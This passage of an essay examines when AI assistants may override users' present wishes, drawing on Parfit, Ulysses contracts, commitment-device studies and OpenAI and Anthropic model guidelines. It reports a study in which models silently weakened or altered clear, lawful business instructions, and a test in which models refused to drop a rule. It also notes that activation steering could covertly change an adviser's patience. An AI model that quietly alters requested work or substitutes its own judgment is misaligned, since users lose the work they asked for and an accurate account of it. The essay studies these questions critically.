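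*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* applies Parfit's argument to a recovered alcoholic whose adult child is likely to become addicted. In fifty years, the child might have liver failure and a very different character. A defender of personal sovereignty could say that the child owns all their successive selves and may do what they like with them. The paper replies that this leaves open which self is the owner, since the person choosing is always the person at one particular time. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that a parent, let alone an assistant, should decide for the present self.

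Parfit's argument seems to give an assistant a stronger reason to withhold help than to interfere. If a user wanted help imposing a grave risk on a stranger who had not agreed to it, most people would expect the assistant to refuse, but not to physically restrain the user. If serious harm to a distant future self is similar, the assistant might decline to help a 16-year-old buy cigarettes. The argument does not extend to a missed evening of study, because the harm is much too small and the person who bears it a month later will be almost the same person.

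### Models as judges of long-term interests

Applying neutrality also requires somebody to estimate what is good for the user at each stage of life, which is hard when the user's values may change. Brink considers someone who wants a career in professional sport, which might mean giving up further education, but who will later value different kinds of success. He recommends compromise where possible, to keep the person's options open. But if only one set of ideals has any worth, he thinks the person has reason to follow it. An assistant that followed this advice would have to judge which of its user's ideals were worthwhile.

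Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when language models make judgments of this kind. In political theory, a delegate votes as the voters would, while a trustee votes according to their own judgment of what is best for the voters. The researchers used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters and asked four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, to vote on their behalf. The questions covered ten contested policies and five on which experts largely agree, each worded in two opposing ways.

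As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would do under a yes and under a no, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version used six five-year periods and multiplied the score for each by α^t, with t running from 0 to 5. At α = 1 every period counts equally, which is temporal neutrality over thirty years. The other version computed

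α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score,

so that a higher α here favours the short term. At its long-term extreme (α = 0) this version ignores the short term completely, and so is not neutral. The main results average the two versions.

On contested policies, weighting the long term moved votes towards the position the model took when it was not representing anyone:

| Agreement with the model's own position, contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
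|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On the policies where experts agree, trustees usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

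Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees can improve decisions on settled questions but bring in the model's biases on contested ones. However, the models' own positions almost always matched the experts' on the settled questions, so trustees might have been moving towards the model's opinion in both cases. Testing this would require questions on which the model disagrees with the experts. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the trustees served their interests.

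Two of the invented voters show that how the trustees weighted time was only part of what changed the votes. Margaret is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored a yes at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and a no at 50 and 40. It would vote yes whatever weight it gave the future, because it was scoring her security rather than her principles. Maria is a Republican who cares for elderly parents. As her trustee, Claude scored a yes on universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no at 75 and 50. With equal weights the two options tie at 125, and the formula treats a tie as a no, so Maria's trustee supports universal healthcare only if the long-term score counts for more.

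### How patient language models are

Developers can't assume that a model will be neutral about time by default. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum from 13 to 20 cents in one week. They then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, and measured how much this changed the discount factor implied by their choices. The largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. The two responsive models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when they imagined living through a disaster.

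This test can't detect present bias, because both payments lie in the future and β would reduce them equally.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire about money and found that models discounted the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. At the human rate they cite, $100 due in 30 days is worth about $72 now, compared with about $87 at the upper limit they report for models. But models may show this patience without taking the user's situation into account. In another test, models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B still picked the larger one about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the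 options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose sensibly at least 95% of the time.

Advice to users can be far from neutral too. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) had a user ask Qwen3-32B whether to take one sum now or another later, with delays from an hour to ten years. On average, the model recommended waiting only if the later sum was at least 2.67 times as large. A neutral adviser would also require a larger later sum, because money received now can earn interest, but at 5% a year the average ratio over the same delays would be only about 1.09. The model's higher ratio may reflect the risk that the later payment would never come, though the question mentioned no such risk.

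The researchers then changed the model's internal activity directly. They calculated the average difference between its activity on long-term and short-term answers, and added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while it wrote its reply. The required ratio fell to 1.12 when they pushed the model toward long-term answers and rose to 8.34 when they pushed it toward short-term ones. For a ten-year delay, the short-term version required more than 56 times as much as the long-term one. The user's question was the same each time, so a user could not tell that someone had made the adviser more or less patient. Fulay and colleagues argue that if an assistant is to act as a trustee at all, its developer should tell users so.

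## When an assistant should hold users to their earlier commitments

Temporal neutrality gives an assistant a reason to disagree with the student on Monday evening, but no authority to refuse. Sunday's instruction doesn't supply that authority just by coming from the student, because Monday's request did too. An earlier instruction can override a later one if the user deliberately set it up to do so and nothing important has changed since. If the student only said "hold me to it", the assistant should remind them of that, ask what they want now, and then do what they say.

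### Tying oneself to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, though Circe has warned him that their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. He does beg, and they tighten the ropes. Philosophers and doctors use the term "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement in which a person asks others to ignore a wish that the person expects to have later.

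In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), the economist Thomas Schelling described a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. Patients could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the clinic, which would post it if a random test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his letter to the state board that could take away his licence. Schelling also discussed women who ask their obstetrician before labour to withhold anaesthetic even if they demand it later. The clinic's patients could still take cocaine, risking severe consequences, whereas these women wanted somebody to deny them the option. Schelling found it hard to say in general whether a helper should obey the earlier request or the later one.

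The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), argued that binding oneself, unlike simply resolving to do something, requires setting up some process outside one's own head. By this standard, the student's instruction on Sunday binds them only if the assistant will act on it on Monday, and it is just a resolution if the assistant gives way as soon as the student asks.

### Why Sunday should rule Monday

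The student was probably calmer on Sunday. Because β reduces the effort and the benefit equally at that distance, Sunday is a good time to weigh one against the other, though the student may misjudge how large the effort will be. Suppose a long day at work has raised the effort of the session from 10 units to 15. With every moment counted equally, the session is now worth 14 − 15 = −1, and the student is right to want to skip it. The assistant can't easily tell whether the student underestimated the effort on Sunday or is exaggerating it now because of tiredness. The earlier instruction may also be the less calm one, as when a student writes it in a panic at two in the morning and reconsiders it over lunch. If calm is what matters, the assistant should follow whichever instruction the student gave calmly, even if it was the later one.

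The student's consent on Sunday to being refused on Monday may not justify the refusal, because people can usually withdraw consent. A patient who agrees to an operation on Sunday can call it off on Monday, and a surgeon who operated anyway would be committing an assault. Consent still binds someone who tries to withdraw it only if they agreed to that as well, as Ulysses did when he told the crew what to do if he begged. Feinberg's view that sovereignty includes the power to bind oneself supports honouring an order like that, but it gives little support for refusing the student if all they did on Sunday was announce a plan.

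Sunday's instruction sometimes expresses the student's settled values, such as wanting to become an engineer, while Monday's expresses a mood, but the reverse can also be true. Someone might give up sweets because of an advertisement, and an unplanned evening with an old friend might matter more to the student than the plan it replaces. To favor the settled values, the assistant would have to decide which ones they are, and people make commitments partly so that nobody has to decide this when the time comes.

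Consent is the best of these grounds because the user can give it deliberately and explicitly. A user's calmness and settled values help an assistant interpret what the user consented to, but they don't give it permission to refuse a request if the user never asked it to.

### Illness, dementia and lost ideals

Some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives while they are well. These ask doctors to treat them when they become ill, in hospital if necessary, even if they refuse. *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) analysed comments from 565 people in the UK who reported having the disorder. About 82% favoured such directives, and most of them explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Treatment under a directive is both what the person wanted when calm and what they consented to. When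 they refuse it, they have temporarily lost much of their ability to decide, as they predicted in writing. But a doctor might mistake ordinary anger for the start of an episode, so a good directive describes the signs of illness that should bring it into effect.

Dementia is a harder case because the person never regains the competence to confirm or revoke an earlier decision. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that, while competent, she had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. Dworkin thought respect for her autonomy required doctors to follow it. He distinguished people's experiential interests, in how their life feels, from their critical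 interests, in living by their own idea of a good life. He thought Margo still had critical interests even though she could no longer think about them.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents usually know little about what dementia would be like for them. She added that many people care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape, and that doctors also have duties to the contented patient in front of them. Her point about information seems the strongest, since Margo can't correct a mistake in a document she no longer understands.

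Even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument does not support refusing the student. He held that an earlier decision stays in force because nobody capable of autonomy has since cancelled it. The student is tired on Monday evening but still capable of autonomy, and is trying to cancel the earlier decision.

Parfit described a case in which a person stays competent but his ideals change. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and tells her to think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggested that she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, so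 the middle-aged man can't release her from it.

The example is powerful, but weakening psychological connections probably don't strengthen the case for self-binding. If the older man is too different from the younger one to release the wife from her promise, it is unclear why the younger man was entitled to give away the older man's property. The example is also more persuasive because the peasants would lose land if the wife broke her promise. If the nobleman had instead made her promise to stop him from ever taking up golf, few people would think she should hold him to it for thirty years. The student's case avoids both problems, because Monday's student is almost exactly the same person as Sunday's and nobody else loses much if the plan fails.

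### Letting oneself off a promise

Philosophers have long questioned whether a promise to oneself can be binding. If Ann promises to lend Ben her car, Ben can release her, but if she promises herself to study, she can release herself whenever she likes. Thomas Hobbes concluded in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Marcus Singer made a similar argument against all duties to oneself in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959).

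Bringing in an assistant doesn't solve the puzzle by itself. If the assistant promises the student on Sunday to withhold the answers, the student can release it from that promise on Monday. The nobleman's wife has the same problem, unless we accept that the man who asks her to break her promise is a different person from the man she made it to.

One reply is that a release has to be valid. A lender who forgives a debt while drunk hasn't clearly forgiven it, and a person in the middle of a manic episode may not be able to release a doctor from a directive. But this doesn't cover an ordinary tired student. A more useful reply is that people can limit when and how they may release someone. The student might tell the assistant on Sunday that any change of mind will take effect only on Tuesday. The student stays in control because they can still cancel the arrangement, but not during the few hours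 when they expect to decide badly. Hobbes could object that the student can cancel the delay too, and logically perhaps they can. But when people put money in an account that requires a month's notice, few people think the bank wrongs them by insisting on the month.

### Commitments and habits in practice

The best evidence on everyday self-binding comes from research on phone use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. The experiment tracked time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, though some participants could get extra time on the same day after a short wait. Although nobody paid them to set limits, having the tool reduced their use of these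 apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

The researchers also paid another randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payment period and was still 19 minutes lower in the following three weeks, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 16% comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups. We would expect the model's estimate to be higher if the limits are easy to get around and people don't fully foresee their own temptation.

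Smokers were less eager to bind themselves. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, 2010) tested a savings account in the Philippines for smokers who wanted to quit. Customers deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers who were offered the account accepted. But smokers who got the offer, including those who turned it down, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who did not, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at 12 months.

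Accepting a commitment isn't good evidence that someone needs it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that could only cost them money. One contract penalised people for going to the gym too rarely, and another for going too often. About half of those who accepted the first also accepted the second. One person could hardly need both, so some of them must have been confused or have answered carelessly. Fewer people wanted a contract when the researchers gave them information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency.

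Others choose the right kind of commitment but make it too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) studied a savings plan in the Philippines in which customers chose their own penalty for missing instalments. The plan increased savings on average, but 55% of customers defaulted and paid the penalty. John found that they had most likely set it too low. They resemble the student who thinks their β is 0.7 when it is really 0.6.

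A commitment can also be too strict. In the model that Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, use, a doctoral student called Alice has a β of 1/3 and expects a reward of 24 for finishing, which feels like 8 while it lies in the future. She gives up if the work ahead feels like more than 8. There are three routes, and each begins with the same task:

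| Route | Cost of each task | True total | How it feels at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 6, 1, 6 | 13 | 8⅓ |
| C | 6, 1, 3, 7 | 17 | 9⅔ |

Alice sets out on route A. After the first task, route B looks slightly easier (1 + 6/3 = 3, against 2 + 4/3 = 3⅓), so she switches. One task later she faces a task that takes 6 units of effort, and route C lets her put most of the work off (3 + 7/3 = 5⅓), so she switches again and ends up on the route that takes the most effort. Her adviser wants her to do the last task on route B. If he leaves her only route B, it feels like 8⅓ at the start and she never begins. If he removes only the detour from B to C, she still sets out on route A, switches to B, and finishes with a total effort of 13. The narrow restriction works because it blocks a detour Alice wasn't planning to take, while the broad one makes the whole project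 look too hard. The adviser has his own aims, but a student who restricts their own choices too broadly could make the same mistake.

An assistant may be able to help without blocking anything. For Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, 517 working adults in the UK and the US each set three goals for the coming month. One group simply typed in their goals, and another first answered written questions about their work and priorities. The third group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The researchers analysed the 323 people who came back two weeks later and passed the attention checks. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own progress as follows:

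| Group | People analysed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 105 | 3.02 |
| Written questions | 111 | 3.34 |
| Chatbot | 107 | 3.45 |

People who used the chatbot, Leon, reported more progress on their goals than people who had no support, by about a third of a standard deviation, but not significantly more than people who answered written questions. Leon made people feel more accountable for their goals than either alternative, and people who felt more accountable reported more progress. Schimpf and colleagues conclude that this feeling is the clearest thing a conversation adds to written reflection. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the study lasted two weeks, relied on people's own reports and found no clear difference in progress between the chatbot and the written questions. Still, Leon made people feel accountable without any power to refuse their requests,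 so for many users, an assistant that remembers the plan and asks how it went may achieve most of what a binding commitment would.

### Old and new instructions in a chat

Suppose the student's two instructions are in the same conversation. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts if both have the same level of authority. Both of the student's messages come from the user, so Monday's request replaces Sunday's instruction. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, and it can consider how much time has passed. In a very long chat, the model may no longer have access to Sunday's message, and the student may not know this.

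OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the newest version with an earlier one and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged", so a later instruction presumably still overrides an earlier one. But the new version includes an example very close to the student's case, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model either places the order at once or flatly refuses. The model should ask whether the user means this as an exception or would rather wait before deciding.

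This is sensible, but the example is easier than it looks. The user asked for protection against *impulsive* orders, so the model follows the original instruction by asking, and an exception the user has thought about doesn't break it. A student who said "don't write the answers even if I insist" has made a stronger request, and the lava cake example doesn't show what the model should do when the student insists. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

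Memory lets an instruction carry over into a new conversation, but doesn't give it extra authority. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. So if the assistant has only inferred that the student usually regrets skipping work, it should follow Monday's request. If the student said on Sunday that the rule should last all term, the model has an explicit instruction to remember, though a later explicit instruction can still replace it. 日本時事新聞 adds that the model must keep what users said separate from what it inferred, and must not make unfounded claims about what it has stored or forgotten.

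Models don't always follow a user's most recent request. In an informal test, EshAlora (2026), in *The lighthouse*, told 19 models to end every reply in a story with a fixed line and to allow no exceptions, even if the user asked for one. Late in the story, the user stepped out of it, said the test was over and asked the models to drop the rule. Thirteen refused. The original instruction had warned that such a request would be part of the story, so refusing was a reasonable reading of it. But most of these models would also have refused a user who really had changed their mind, and that user couldn't have known in advance whether a given model would agree.

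A developer could make the outcome more predictable by building self-binding into an app. In OpenAI's scheme, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so an app could let the student write a rule on Sunday and store it as a developer instruction with an expiry date. A message on Monday would not override it. The developer would then have control over how the student spends the evening, so the student needs to know exactly what they have agreed to and how to get out of it.

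### When a request should bind

An assistant should treat an earlier instruction as binding only if it meets five conditions:

1. It is explicit. The user said it, and said that it should survive a later request to drop it. The assistant must not infer this from past behaviour.
2. It is informed. The user knew what the assistant would refuse to do, and the facts behind the decision still hold.
3. It is narrow. It covers one problem set or one app, and leaves the rest of the evening alone.
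4. It has an end date, after which the user has to renew it.
5. It has a delayed exit. The user can always cancel, but the cancellation takes effect later.

The delayed exit matters most when the temptation comes back every evening. On Monday, the student values that evening's session at −1.6, so they would cancel if they could exit immediately. If cancelling on Monday takes effect on Tuesday, they are deciding about Tuesday's session, which they value at +2.4, just as they valued Monday's session on Sunday. They have no reason to cancel unless they have really changed their mind about studying.

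A 20-minute wait works differently because the effort is still due that evening. The student still wants to skip it, so the wait helps only if it is annoying enough to deter them or if their mood changes in the meantime. With the usual numbers, the annoyance has to exceed 1.6 units. A milder wait fails in the same way as the penalties that John's savers chose.

Since people also accept commitments by accident, the assistant should explain on Sunday what the commitment will mean. It might tell the student that if they ask for answers on Monday evening, it will refuse until midnight, and ask whether they really want that. Some students will say no, and it is better for them to realize this on Sunday than on Monday evening.

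Suppose the student agrees, and on Monday evening writes "ignore what I told you on Sunday". If they explain that the university has just made the exam optional, the assistant should release them at once, because Sunday's instruction was only meant to guard against tiredness in the evening. The assistant shouldn't ask for proof. A student willing to invent an announcement can just as easily open another assistant, and honest students would resent being questioned. When more is at stake, the user should say beforehand what new information would justify releasing them. For example, a gambler who has asked an assistant to block deposits will very likely hear of a supposed sure winner, so they should say in advance that such tips don't count.

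If the student gives no reason, or says only that they are tired, they are in the situation they foresaw on Sunday. The assistant should decline to write the answers that evening, remind the student that they asked for this and when it ends, and offer to start the first problem together. The refusal is justified because the student explicitly asked for it, loses one evening by it, and can still write the answers themselves. If keeping to the instruction would put someone in danger, the assistant should drop it, whatever the user agreed to.

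Most users will never set up anything so careful. If the student said only "hold me to it" on Sunday, the assistant should quote that back and ask whether tonight is a deliberate exception. If the student says it is, the assistant should write the answers.

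## What the user would want on reflection

An assistant that asks a tired student whether tonight is a deliberate exception gives the student a chance to think again. It might go further and try to work out for itself what the student would want on reflection, then act on that. Philosophers have used this idea as the basis for a theory of what is good for a person, and OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on it in their instructions to their models. The idea gives an assistant good reason to ask questions and supply information, but very little reason to overrule anyone.

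### The ideal adviser

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagined Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want in Lonnie's actual condition.

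Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), on which a person has reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do, in their actual situation, if they were fully rational. Smith later illustrated this with a squash player who has just lost a match and is angry enough to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly calm player would walk over and shake the opponent's hand, but if the angry player walked over, he would hit him. His calm self would therefore advise him to leave the court. In the same way, a well-rested student might work for three hours on Monday evening but advise their tired self to do a single problem and go to bed.

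Smith expected all fully rational people to want the same things in the same circumstances, whereas Railton allowed that they might want different things. Railton's view is safer for an assistant, because one that accepted Smith's might try to work out what a user would want on reflection by studying other people, and never ask the user.

### Which version of the user

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that anyone could be as well informed as these theories require. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences depend on not having had others. Someone who has lived in big cities can't find out what it is like to have known only village life. The order matters too, since a quiet life may feel dull after an exciting one but pleasant before it. Even if the adviser forgot each life before starting the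 next and regained all the memories at the end, it is unclear why anyone should trust the resulting verdict. Sobel also worried that an adviser so superior to the ordinary person might see that person's life much as we might see life after a severe brain injury, and not want it to continue.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that what people take from the facts depends on their personality. An anxious person and a bold one can read the same accident statistics and want different things. A fully informed adviser must therefore have some personality, and acquiring all that information would change it. An adviser who stays very like the user will fail to absorb some of the facts, but if the adviser changes a great deal, the user can reasonably ask why a stranger's opinion should settle anything.

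These objections seriously weaken the theory as a definition of a good life. They matter less on Monday evening, when the student needs only a few facts: what the exam covers, how tired they are and what happened the last time they skipped a session. A more modest test would credit a user with a reflective preference only if every reasonable way of thinking the matter through led to the same answer. Lonnie easily passes this test. The student whose old friend is in town may not, because the answer could depend on whether they think first about the exam or the friend. The test avoids inventing a preference for that student, but it also gives no answer in many of the cases where people most want advice.

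### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October revision of the Model Spec, says that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. One of the Model Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

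In a passage on reflection that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against two failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases the user didn't foresee, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. In its example, a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think, but it must not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

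OpenAI gave part of its reasoning earlier in the year in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The same worry applies to a company's view of what is good for each user.

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training its model, Claude. Under this document, Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Respecting autonomy means that Claude may voice a concern about how a user wants a bug fixed but should still try to fix it that way. Attending to wellbeing means giving weight to the user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

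A later passage of the constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills, as the student did on Sunday. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

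### One hard request

The angry email is an easy case if the user wrote it in a rage and would be grateful for a reminder. Suppose instead that a woman has quarrelled with her father and asks the assistant to email him that she won't come to his seventieth birthday. She adds, "Don't ask me if I'm sure." The assistant remembers that she regretted two similar emails, but also that she has been trying to stop giving in to him.

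Her earlier regrets suggest that she will wish she had waited, but her history also supports the opposite prediction. OpenAI's passage mentions choices that seem harder in the moment but better serve a person's deeper commitments, and standing up to her father could be one. A cautious assistant might miss this possibility, because it is easier to picture her regretting an email she sent than regretting years of leaving such emails unsent.

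Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant may mention the two earlier emails if it judges this appropriate, and then it should send the new one. The rule leaves open whether her instruction not to ask makes even a brief mention inappropriate. Anthropic's rule probably leads to the same result, since going to the party is clearly her own decision. But Askell and colleagues ask Claude to balance autonomy against wellbeing without giving fixed weights, so a version of Claude that gave her wellbeing enough weight might ask again or keep offering gentler drafts. The main limit on this is the instruction not to be paternalistic, and people disagree about whether asking a second time is paternalistic.

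Mowshowitz sees a similar, wider contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. A rule makes it easier for the woman to predict what will happen to her email, but judgment may do better when the facts are unusual, for example if her message suggests that she is in danger. The angry email also supports Mowshowitz's complaint about overdetermined examples, since a developer can't learn from it how many times the model may ask, or what the model should do when the user has forbidden the question or her history gives conflicting evidence.

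Models may also depart from either rule. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so.

| Model | Tasks with a silent change |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
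| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of these changes, Claude admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. These were business documents, so the rates may differ for personal emails. But quietly changing a personal email would be worse than openly refusing to help. If the assistant quietly softened the woman's email, she would not send what she meant to send, and nothing would prompt her to reconsider it. Anthropic's example about the bug rules this out, since Claude is supposed to voice its concern and then do the work as asked.

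### When the prediction is wrong

Even a fairly good predictor of regret would often be wrong about a particular email. Suppose people would regret 10 of every 100 angry emails they ask an assistant to send. The assistant correctly flags 8 of those 10, but it also flags 18 of the 90 that nobody would regret. Only 8 of its 26 warnings (about 31%) are right. If it asks a question each time it flags an email, it wastes a few seconds in 18 cases and may prevent 8 regrets. If it refuses each time, it blocks 18 emails that users would not have regretted sending. These numbers are invented, but when regret is uncommon, most warnings are false alarms unless the predictor is very accurate.

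Refusing also makes it harder for the assistant to find out that it was wrong. If the woman's email never goes out, neither she nor the assistant learns how her father would have reacted. If the assistant asks and she sends the email anyway, what she says later can correct its understanding of her.

### When the assistant produces the reflection

An assistant's prediction of what a user would want on reflection can also come true because the assistant made it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including interaction with whoever is asking about them. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak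 or uncertain. Someone who hesitates over an email and then deletes it at the assistant's suggestion may therefore decide afterwards that they had wanted to delete it all along.

When a recommendation system changes what a user likes, the result can look like more accurate prediction. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses a streaming service that suggests a type of film a viewer only moderately likes. The service could improve its predictions by revising them, or by continuing to suggest similar films until the viewer grows fond of them, since people tend to like what they see repeatedly.

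Suppose 100 users are about to send angry emails. If the assistant asks, "Won't you regret this tomorrow?", 70 of them hold back. If it asks, "Is there anything you want to change first?", only 40 do. Assuming the first question never makes anyone more inclined to send, 40 people hold back either way, 30 send either way, and 30 hold back only when asked the first question. An assistant that predicted regret and asked the first question would seem to have been right about 70 people. By the modest test, it found a reflective preference to hold back in only 40 of them and created that preference in the other 30 by how it worded the question.

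Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how assistants change people's preferences over time, and one of their conditions is that people endorse the result on reflection. That condition is weak on its own, because an assistant skilled enough to change what people want could change what they endorse too. Their other conditions include limits on manipulation and a sound basis in fact. The assistant can ask an open question before it gives an opinion, and a developer can vary the wording at random to see how many answers change with it.

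The influence need not be deliberate. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might be undermining users' judgment about beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the problem appeared to be growing.

### Choices that change the chooser

In the cases so far, the user has a preference or could form one by thinking about the facts. Villiger calls a choice easy if a person could in principle rank the options this way, and thinks AI can make such choices faster and more accurate. For example, it might tell someone about to try shellfish for the first time about a risk they had missed, the roughly 3% chance of an allergic reaction.

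Other choices are hard because the options are on a par, an idea developed by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone may find that careers in law and music are good in such different ways that neither is better. They aren't equal either, because a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice. Chang thinks a person can then create a reason by committing to one option. Villiger argues that an assistant can support this process, for instance by prompting the person to think about what they are willing to stand for. It can't report the person's preference in advance, because that preference doesn't exist until the person commits.

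Villiger also discusses transformative choices, which the philosopher L. A. Paul made famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014) with the example of having a first child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. Suppose a woman now rates a life without children at 6 and a life with them at 4, but would rate them at 2 and 9 if she had a child. Even on calm reflection, she would prefer whichever life she has at the time. Asking which choice she would later endorse doesn't solve this, because she would endorse either one, and the rating of 9 comes from values she doesn't yet hold. By that test, people should also join any sect whose members end up glad they joined.

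Villiger concludes that AI can't make such a choice rational for someone who couldn't choose rationally without it. He assumes an ideal system that draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the mistakes of present models. An assistant could still help this woman by drawing on the experiences of thousands of parents who once resembled her, and telling her how many of them were lonely, short of money, or glad. But those parents judge their lives by what they care about now, and she couldn't learn from their reports whether to decide by her present values or by the ones she might acquire.

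### Asking, informing, delaying and overriding

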